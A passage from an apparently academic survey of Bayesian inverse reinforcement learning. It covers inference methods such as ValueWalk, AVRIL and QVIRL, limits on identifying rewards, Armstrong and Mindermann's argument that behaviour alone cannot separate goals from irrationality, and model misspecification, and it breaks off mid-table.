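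A Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. Levine and colleagues therefore use a small set of representative states and estimate the reward at the other states from those. With 100 points instead of 1,024, the inversion takes about a thousandth of the time. They find only the most probable values at those points, so the observer doesn't learn how uncertain the reward is. The program still has to plan for every reward it tries.

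Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid replanning by learning the likelihood from demonstrations. This requires demonstrations from several training tasks with known rewards. They estimate the probability of a choice under a new candidate reward as a weighted average over the training data, giving more weight to demonstrators with similar rewards. They prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards equivalent to the true one as data accumulate, and report that it does so with fewer demonstrations than older Bayesian methods need.

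In an example with two training foragers, one has the reward (1, 0) and goes left 73% of the time, and the other has the reward (0, 1) and goes left 27% of the time. The candidate reward (0.5, 0.5) is equally far from both, so the estimate is 50%, which is correct. For (2, 0), a Gaussian weighting with a width of 1 gives the first forager 88% of the weight, so the estimate is 68%, but a softmax forager with η = 1 would go left 88% of the time. The method interpolates between the training rewards and does poorly beyond them, so it needs training tasks that cover the plausible rewards.

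### PolicyWalk and the most probable reward

PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, reduces planning by moving only between neighbouring points on a grid of reward functions. It stores the optimal policy for its current point. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the program can compute them for the new point by solving linear equations. It then checks whether any action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes. If none does, the old policy is still optimal. Otherwise, the program improves the old policy until it is optimal, which usually takes only a few steps.

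With γ = 0.9, the mouse walks past a crumb worth 1 to reach cheese worth 3 two steps further on. If the sampler lowers the cheese's reward to 2.9, walking on is still worth about 2.35, more than the crumb, so the policy doesn't change. The sampler has to update the policy only when the cheese's reward falls below about 1.23.

A sampler also has to run long enough for its samples to represent the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk needs a number of steps proportional to N² for N states, assuming a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by N. They argue that the limit on rewards is harmless because scaling the rewards up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

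Under a softmax policy, however, shrinking the rewards has the same effect as shrinking η. With 1,000 states, rewards of at most 0.001, γ = 0.9 and η = 1, Q-values differ by at most 0.02, so the modelled demonstrator picks the better of two actions at most 50.5% of the time. The theorem therefore covers demonstrators who act almost at random, whose recorded behaviour gives little information about their rewards. The constant that multiplies N² is also enormous, because with these numbers it includes a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷.

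*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) searches for the single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of sampling from the posterior. It does this using gradient ascent on the posterior. Each policy is optimal for a whole region of reward functions, so the program stores every policy it has solved and reuses it whenever the search returns to that region. The paper also shows that several older methods, including maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, are MAP estimates with particular likelihoods and priors.

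Choi and Kim argue that the MAP estimate is better than the posterior mean and quicker to find. In their example, five states form a row with a reward of 1 at the right end and 0.1 at the left, and the demonstrator heads right from every state. Under the posterior mean, the optimal action at the left end is to stay there, while the MAP estimate gives the demonstrator's policy. On a grid of 576 squares with 36 unknown weights, planning for the MAP estimate lost 0.16 in value, compared with 2.21 for the posterior mean estimated by sampling. On a grid of 1,024 squares with 256 weights, the losses were 0.77 and 0.90.

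This need not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that planning for the posterior mean loses least on average, because the theorem assumes that the model is right and the sampler has converged. Choi and Kim's demonstrator was optimal, but a softmax model allows for mistakes, so planning for the mean can reasonably lead to different actions. The sampler may also have stopped too early on the grids. The drawback of a MAP estimate is that it gives only one reward, with no measure of how many others fit almost as well.

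### Working backwards from Q-values

All these methods start from a reward and compute the Q-values. The reverse calculation is much easier. Suppose a mouse can be in a bare room or a larder, and at each step can stay or cross to the other room. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If we know all four optimal Q-values, the value of each room is the larger of its two, say 9 for the bare room and 10 for the larder. By Bellman's equation, the reward for each action is its Q-value minus 0.9 times the value of the room the mouse ends up in.

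| Action | Q-value | Value of the room it leads to | Reward = Q-value − 0.9 × that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare room, stay | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Bare room, cross | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Larder, stay | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Larder, cross | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |

To compute values from rewards, a program can start with values of zero and apply Bellman's equation repeatedly. After one round the larder's estimated value is 1, after two rounds 1.9, and after three 2.71. It takes 66 rounds to come within 0.01 of the true value, 10. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and it takes 917 rounds. Other planners need fewer rounds but do more computation in each.

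ValueWalk, a sampler from a 2024 paper, proposes Q-values instead of rewards. It computes the likelihood of the observed behaviour from the Q-values, then calculates the rewards with one Bellman step and evaluates their prior probability. The calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the posterior's gradient to propose distant points that are still likely to be accepted.

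Changing from rewards to Q-values also changes how much space each policy takes up, so the prior needs a correction factor, the determinant of I − γP, where P gives the probability of going from one state and action to the next under the optimal policy. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the factor made no significant difference in practice. That is plausible when the recorded behaviour determines which policy is optimal, because the factor is then constant. In the two-room example, however, the factor is 0.01 if staying in both rooms is optimal and 0.1 if going to the larder and staying there is optimal. With little data, a sampler without the factor would make the first policy ten times too probable relative to the second.

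The table gives the seconds needed for the equivalent of one independent sample.

| Sampler | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, gradients made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and switching to Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors, which left open whether the square where each trip ended had a positive or a slightly negative reward. The demonstrator might have gone there because it was good, or to escape small negative rewards everywhere else.

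When states are continuous, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates the Q-values. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, it needed fewer demonstrations to match the demonstrators than AVRIL, an earlier method. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### AVRIL and its narrow uncertainty

AVRIL, the method of Chan and van der Schaar, uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The program picks a simple family of distributions, here Gaussians, and adjusts one member, q, until it is as close as possible to the posterior. It does this by maximising

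(average of log P(D | ρ) over rewards drawn from q) − (distance of q from the prior)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals the prior. The first term is the difficult one, because each reward drawn from q has its own optimal Q-values. AVRIL avoids planning by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a single set of Q-values that stands in for all of them. To keep the two consistent, the program adds a third term for each step in the record:

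λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

The bracketed expression is the reward implied by the Q-values, so this term is large when that reward has high probability under q. AVRIL needs only a record of past behaviour and no access to the environment, which suits medicine, where a program can't experiment on patients.

AVRIL understates the uncertainty because it uses a single set of Q-values. Under the true posterior, many sets of Q-values fit the record, and each implies different rewards. AVRIL's one set implies one reward for each step, and the third term increases as q concentrates around that reward. For a state and action that occur once in the record, if the implied reward equals the prior mean, the sum of the second and third terms is largest when the variance of q is 1 − λ times the prior variance. If λ is 0, q is the prior, and if λ is 1 or more, its variance shrinks to zero. The uncertainty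 that AVRIL reports therefore depends on λ, which the user chooses.

On a grid of nine squares, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found that the computed posterior over rewards narrowed as λ increased. With λ = 0.1, it was essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five squares, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight squares.

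Two papers apply AVRIL to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses it to train models to behave as people want, and *X-KD* (2026) builds on it for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Both describe the recorded behaviour as optimal and model it with a softmax policy. The 2024 paper adds that AVRIL's Q-network must learn the values of a reward that keeps changing during training. Any version that keeps a single set of Q-values will also tend to understate its uncertainty.

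### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL) combines AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's approach of inferring Q-values first and computing rewards from them. Bajgar and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a list of numbers that determines how strongly that Q-value is correlated with others. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, so the demonstrations determine the differences between Q-values within a state much better than their overall level.

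Gaussians don't pass neatly through the rest of the model, so QVIRL approximates at two points:

- **The value of the next state** is the largest of several Gaussian Q-values, and this maximum is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses Clark's method, which takes the Q-values two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has mean 0.56. A simpler version uses only the action with the highest mean, which would give 0 and, with γ = 0.9, overstate the reward by 0.51.
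- **The probability of an action** is an average of softmax probabilities over uncertain Q-values, which has no exact formula. QVIRL shrinks the gap between two actions according to how uncertain that gap is. With η = 1, a gap of 1 gives the better action a probability of 0.73 if the gap is certain. If the two Q-values are independent with standard deviations of 1, the probability falls to 0.69.

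With these steps, the rewards are also Gaussian, so the program can compare them with a Gaussian prior. In continuous problems, it does this on batches of states, and the user has to choose how much weight the comparison gets relative to the recorded behaviour.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference for the true posterior and set AVRIL's λ to the value that worked best on separate grids. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

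| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the sampled posterior over rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Share of true rewards inside the 90% interval | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return when planning for the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |
| Return in the worst 10% of cases, for a cautious policy | 62 | 50 | 14 |

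QVIRL's intervals are about as wide as they should be, and its policies are nearly as good as ValueWalk's. It is less accurate about unlikely but bad outcomes (last row). On average, about a fifth of the probability in its predictions would have to move between actions to match ValueWalk's, only slightly less than for AVRIL (third row).

The width of the posterior affects what a learner should do. In one small example, the observer knows every reward except that of one square, and a single demonstration leaves open whether that square is worth crossing. Under the mean reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. A learner that plans for the mean minus two standard deviations goes around, because crossing is then worth only 2.7. An observer can also use its uncertainty to choose which demonstration to ask for next. In the random grids, QVIRL chose almost as well as ValueWalk,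 while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests.

On Lunar Lander and a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods matched it with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and 3 on the motorway. On two Atari games, QVIRL learned from 20 demonstrations recorded as raw pixels.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log probability of held-out actions, Pong and Space Invaders |
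|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 19.1 | 597 | −14.8, −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn, which fits one set of Q-values | 20.0 | 740 | −12.4, −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.8, −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.1, −5.2 |

QVIRL plays about as well as IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior, and predicts the demonstrator's actions much better. Its predictions are still poor, so a learned policy can play well without accurately describing how the demonstrator chooses. Both games normally have six actions, so if the last column shows averages per action in natural logarithms, guessing uniformly would score −1.8, better than every method in the table.

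Each run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except for the Atari games. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor and Space Invaders about 7 hours.

### Inferring flaws at the same scale

ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL all assume softmax choice with a fixed η. In its experiments, QVIRL was given the η that had generated the demonstrations, except in the test of wrong η values. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler of 2011 inferred η along with the reward, but had to plan again for every candidate.

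Adding η to ValueWalk seems to need little extra computation, since the program uses it only to turn Q-values into action probabilities. The prior on rewards would then have to separate η from the scale of the rewards, as in the older models. It is less clear how to add systematic mistakes. The demonstrator's actions reflect its own estimates of the Q-values, and the shortcut can recover the reward with a single Bellman step only if those estimates satisfy an equation that the program can invert.

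This scheme should also handle false beliefs about what actions do, if the program uses the demonstrator's believed probabilities in the Bellman step instead of the real ones. Suppose the mouse wrongly believes that crossing from the bare room succeeds only half the time. The same Q-value of 9 then implies a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 9.5 = 0.45 for crossing, where a correct belief would imply 0. ValueWalk already has a version for observers who don't know the environment, which samples transition probabilities together with Q-values and uses the recorded moves as evidence about the real world. For a mistaken demonstrator, the observer would have to rely less on those moves when inferring the believed probabilities, as Wei and colleagues do with their weight on accurate beliefs.

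The posterior is harder to compute when the agent is subject to temptation. In the model of Evans and colleagues, the value of an action now depends on its value one step into the future, which depends on its value two steps into the future, and so on. No single table of Q-values determines the reward, so the one-step shortcut doesn't apply. For an agent that stops searching early, there is no equation to invert, so SIPS simulates the search instead.

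The observer can also learn the mistakes from examples. The kernel density method estimates how demonstrators with known rewards behave, without a formula for their choices. Mandyam and colleagues assume that their training demonstrators are experts, but if those demonstrators kept making the same mistake, the estimated likelihood would include it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Both methods need demonstrations with known rewards, from demonstrators who make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent whose reward is unknown.

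## Whether behaviour can separate goals from irrationality

An observer without demonstrations whose rewards are known has to infer both the reward and the planner (the function that turns a reward into a policy, including any mistakes) from the same behaviour. Different pairs of reward and planner can explain that behaviour equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, some disappears when the observer watches the agent in more environments, and the rest remains however much the observer sees.

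### Ambiguity that does no harm

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions equivalent if an optimal agent would behave identically under both in every possible environment. Rescaling or shifting a reward function gives an equivalent one. To check whether two functions are equivalent, they subtract the lowest reward from each and divide by the range, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The functions are equivalent exactly when the results match, which means they differ only in scale and offset.

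For a softmax demonstrator, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling η, so a forager with the reward (2, 0) and η = 0.5 behaves like one with (1, 0) and η = 1. A program that plans for either reward will make the same choices, so the observer can choose the reward's scale by convention. Setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 also fixes η. But the scale matters if the observer has to weigh one demonstrator's wants against another's, because behaviour doesn't show which of two foragers cares more about its food.

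A constant reward can't be rescaled in this way, and no series of experiments can rule it out, because an indifferent agent can act exactly like an agent that wants something. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore sometimes mistake an agent that wants something for an indifferent one, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to identify only rewards that are not constant.

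### Ambiguity that new environments remove

Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value, to a lesser degree, a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows roughly how much less it values y.

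If the observer can build any environment it likes, very few are enough to pin down an optimal agent's reward:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. Keep the winners and repeat until one state, the best, is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
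4. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. The state's reward, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, is then close to 1 − α.

Each environment can test many states at once. With 100 states, about 21 environments determine every reward to within 0.01. Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

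Cao and colleagues study demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy policy with a known η. They prove that a policy fits a reward function exactly when the function has the form

ρ(s, a) = (1/η) × ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v(s′) over possible next states s′)

where v can be any function of the state. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to infer but only 30 independent action probabilities to infer them from, so ten numbers remain free. These are the ten values of v. Rawat and Rust note that adding one restriction per state makes the two counts match, but the behaviour doesn't say which restriction is right.

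The same behaviour can fit rewards that arrive at different times. Suppose a mouse in a hallway can go to the larder or leave, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9. It goes to the larder 71% of the time if the cheese there is worth 1, and also if the cheese is worth nothing but it enjoys the walk there by 0.9. A second mouse with the same tastes but γ = 0.5 would go 62% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so observing both mice distinguishes the two cases.

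Cao and colleagues prove that a demonstrator's policies under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant. They warn that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward if the two cases are too similar. A single environment can be enough if the demonstrator has a fixed number of steps left. Its policy then changes as time runs out, and under conditions that Cao and colleagues specify, those changes determine the reward up to a constant.

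All of these results require the observer to know how the demonstrator plans. Amin and Singh assume it is optimal, and Cao and colleagues assume it is a softmax planner. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to agents such as hyperbolic discounters, but still assumes the form of discounting is known. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfect softmax planner would have to know the exact value of every action, and people don't.

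### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about the planner. To make the task as easy as they can, they suppose the observer already knows the demonstrator's whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that never arise. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward, and a pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the policy.

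"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy. A planner maps a reward function to a policy, and one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

In the example of the chess beginner who leaves the queen undefended, each row of the table predicts every move the beginner will ever make.

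| Planner | Reward | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the beginner's moves whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | The beginner wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the beginner makes, 0 for any other | The beginner wanted to make every move, including the one that lost the queen |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the beginner makes, 0 for any other | The beginner always does what it most dislikes |
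| Tries to get the reward but overlooks threats | Winning | The beginner wants to win and plays badly |
| Reverses the reward, then plans like the one above | Losing | The beginner wants to lose but plans as if it wanted to win |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the top three rows degenerate. The fourth row is the intended explanation, and the fifth is its double negation. An assistant that planned for the reward in the second row would help the beginner lose more queens. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that AI systems trained on human behaviour could make this kind of error, mistaking irrational habits for values and optimising for them.

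An observer who can't rule out any reward can't plan safely either. Suppose the forager's reward is either (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the observer must choose a path on its behalf. Tossing a coin loses 0.5 per visit on average under either reward, and any other policy loses more under one of them, so the observer can't guarantee a loss below half the maximum of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. One reviewer of their paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) thought that applying the result to preferences had taken little work, and that the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

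### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a planner-reward pair as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A simplicity prior then halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. They show in three steps that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits:

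1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy, and suppose its program is K bits long.
2. Add a short instruction that runs this planner on this reward, which produces the policy.
3. Add another short instruction that wraps the policy in a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and do this".

The resulting program has K + c bits, where c is the length of the added instructions. The proof applies only to languages in which such basic operations are short, because a designer could create a language that makes c enormous or gives the intended pair a one-symbol name. In languages where these operations are short, the shortest programs for a pair and its double negation differ in length by at most c bits, because adding two minus signs to a program for one gives a program for the other.

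| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs fit any policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits | Proved for "reasonable" languages |
| A pair and its double negation are within c bits of each other | Proved for "reasonable" languages |
| The intended pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate pairs | Conjectured |

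The proved results don't show that a Bayesian observer would choose a degenerate pair. Each extra bit of complexity halves the prior probability, so if c is 20 and the intended pair is the simplest, the degenerate pairs could be about a million times less probable. The observer would choose a degenerate pair for its simplicity only if the conjecture in the last row is true.

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's informal arguments for the conjecture is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to encode such differences, because it implies how far each of a person's choices falls short of their goals. Under the degenerate pairs, that shortfall is the same in every situation.

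They also argue that judgements of what is rational depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the right answer to well-known decision puzzles. Some change their minds after hearing an argument, and the order of questions can affect what they say about their own values. A pair that matches one person's judgement therefore contains information about that person that isn't in the demonstrator's policy. Finally, they argue that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

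Measuring simplicity differently doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain among the best if the measure also counts running time. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the pair with zero reward and a planner that ignores reward. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex still allows a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another in others.

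### Whether the intended pair could be the simplest

A NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted paper assumed the crucial step about complexity without justifying it, but the authors' response persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. The revised paper presents the step as a conjecture. A critic later pressed the objection in an online exchange, arguing that the same reasoning would also defeat Occam's razor in physics.

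Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws. Degenerate combinations exist here too, such as an empty universe with the law "then everything that happened happens", or initial conditions that list all of history with laws that do nothing. A short program can build either one from the true laws and conditions, so both are nearly as simple as the true combination. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

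The critic also argued that the intended pair may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the beginner's moves come from wanting to win and overlooking threats, the shortest program for those moves may contain exactly that goal and that weakness. Every degenerate pair would then have to contain the intended pair plus a wrapper. Failing for a long time to find the right decomposition proves little, since physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either.

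Defenders of the paper answered that physicists want to predict events, and every combination of laws and conditions that fits the observations makes the same predictions. An observer who wants to help the beginner, by contrast, has to take the reward from the pair and plan for it better than the beginner does, so it matters which pair is right. The critic replied that physicists also separate laws from conditions, to work out what would have happened under different conditions. But the beginner's policy already covers every situation, including those that never happen, and the reward still can't be inferred from it.

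The defenders also restated the point about biases. The intended pair yields both the policy and a detailed list of the demonstrator's errors, so it is at least as complex as the shortest program that yields both. It must therefore be longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, unless the errors are easy to work out from the policy. The critic objected that this argument is circular. If the shortest program for the policy contains the intended pair, it needs little extra code to output the list of errors too.

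The critic seems right that nobody has established the conjecture. Whether it is true depends partly on how brains work. If nothing like a reward function drives people's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour probably won't divide neatly into a reward and a planner. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) takes a view of this kind, treating rational choice as a norm that people learn from their society. It argues that Occam's razor favours this account because it needs neither a built-in drive to maximise utility nor a separate utility function for each context. Such a theory may predict behaviour well, but an observer who wants to know somebody's goals would still need a way to infer them from the learned norms.

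The double negation is still a problem even if the intended pair is the simplest. "Maximise" and "minimise" take about equally long to write, and reversing the signs on a list of good things doesn't make it longer. The prior therefore gives little reason to prefer a beginner who wants to win over one who wants to lose. In physics, two cancelling minus signs are harmless because the theory makes the same predictions, but here the observer would act on the reward alone, so the signs would no longer cancel.

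### Why better experiments don't settle it

Even a clever experiment may fail to expose a false explanation. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, tests this with a person who bids for chocolate. The person bids $6 for milk chocolate, which the seller calls "sweet", and $4 for dark chocolate, which the seller calls "sour". The bids rise by $1 if the seller has just mentioned a high number and fall by $1 after a low one.

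The person may prefer milk chocolate. They may instead value dark chocolate at $6 and milk at $4, but be biased by the words, so that "sweet" adds $2 to a bid and "sour" takes $2 off. Or the words may change how much they enjoy the chocolate. The seller's number may also bias the bids, or the person may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The three explanations involving the chocolate and the two involving the number make six combinations of bias and preference, all with the same bids.

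The observer could let the person choose which number the seller mentions. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should pick a low one, which gives them both that enjoyment and a lower price. Someone who knows they are biased should pick a number that doesn't distort their bid. But if the person picks such a number, the observer can still call them fully rational by adding another pleasure to their reward. This looks contrived only because we already assume that people want money and don't enjoy such things for their own sake. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, but an observer can't infer them from behaviour alone.

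Assuming the demonstrator uses the same planner in every task doesn't fix this either. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, try to learn the planner with a neural network from behaviour on many tasks. They point out that an optimal demonstrator would behave exactly like one that minimises the opposite reward on every task. So they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks.

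### A forager that might do the opposite of what it wants

The softmax model also allows the double negation, because a negative η describes a forager that prefers worse actions to better ones. With the reward (0, 1) and η = −1, the forager goes left 73% of the time, just as it does with (1, 0) and η = 1. Swapping the two rewards and changing the sign of η leaves the probabilities unchanged for any value of η, so every record of behaviour is equally probable under both descriptions.

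The models in earlier sections exclude this by requiring η to be positive. Suppose instead that the observer puts the Gamma(1, 1) prior on the size of η and a separate prior on its sign. The forager goes left on 70% of its visits, and the two rewards have equal prior probability.

| Prior probability that η is positive | Probability of (1, 0) after 10 visits | After 100 visits | With unlimited data |
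|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | More than 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a symmetric prior, the observer learns nothing about which path the forager wants. With any other prior, the observer's final confidence about the path equals its initial confidence that the forager pursues its goals rather than works against them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version. If two possible worlds produce the same observations but require different actions, any method that relies only on those observations is wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many observations it has.

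Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra ingredient a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, that the observer can't get from behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In a Bayesian model, the policy prior, P(π | ρ), contains these assumptions. Two examples are limiting η to positive values and assuming that a demonstrator's mistakes rarely lose it much reward. The second doesn't exclude indifference, so a flat reward received most of the probability in the ε-optimality example.

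Requiring a positive η is a modest assumption. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study people who choose between two short trajectories. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that the weakest assumption that still allows learning may be that a person picks the option they prefer more than half the time. A stronger assumption about the form of the noise also makes it possible to separate goals from some false beliefs.

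One method for learning from a person's comparisons of trajectories scores each trajectory by the rewards along it plus the value the person expects after it ends. It infers this expected value separately from the reward, so the person's expectations can be wrong without distorting the inferred reward. In a test, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could go through an outer wall and come out on the opposite side, so their choices differed. The method recovered the same reward from both, though it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the average error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needed fewer when both trajectories ended in the same square, because the person's beliefs about what happens next then cancel out. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the test provides little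 evidence of how well it would work with real people's comparisons.

### Where the assumptions might come from

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that they didn't learn purely from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the preference stance, we treat it as having preferences that it may pursue badly. If this stance is largely instinctive, that would explain why the right split between goals and errors feels obvious to us but is hard to write down.

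An observer could also start from tasks where people already agree on the goal, as when the forager wants water on dry days. Shah and colleagues tested this approach with simulated demonstrators who had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, using a neural network to learn how the demonstrators planned. This could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was a poor planner, and using it in place of an exact planner lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The approach also assumes that the demonstrator has the same biases in the tasks with unknown rewards, and people may have different habits for different tasks.

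Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and a planner that lies or doesn't know its own goals can explain any answer. Statements help once the observer assumes that they are usually sincere and roughly accurate. Few people would object to that assumption, though it is weakest where people misunderstand themselves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of whether people can instead be led to express their preferences in the way that a learning algorithm already assumes.

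Armstrong and Mindermann argue that evolution does not offer a neutral standard for judging human errors, because using it would mistake evolution's goals for ours, and the two certainly differ. Evolution might seem to offer such a standard because many apparent errors could be good strategies for a brain with limited time in the environments where humans evolved.

An observer who can look inside the demonstrator has more evidence than behaviour alone. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge her chances from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls in either case. If Alice were a program, the observer might be able to tell from her code whether she estimates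 Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the observer would have to be sure that a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning really represents that, and neurons in a human brain have no labels.

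## What happens when the model of the agent is wrong

An observer has to assume something about how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions, and with people the assumption is never exactly true. How much this distorts the inferred reward depends on which part of the assumption is false. An observer can badly misjudge how noisy the demonstrator's actions are and still infer a useful reward, but in the worst case an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the observer's conclusion.

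### Errors that leave the answer right

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use two planners to describe the problem. The observer assumes the demonstrator uses planner f, but the demonstrator uses planner g. The observer sees the demonstrator's whole policy, g(ρ\*), where ρ\* is the true reward, and infers a reward ρ′ for which f(ρ′) = g(ρ\*). A strict standard requires ρ′ to rank all policies in the same order as ρ\*. A looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

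| The observer assumes | It gets the optimal policies right if the demonstrator | It ranks all policies correctly if the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | Takes exactly the optimal actions | No guarantee, even if the assumption is true |
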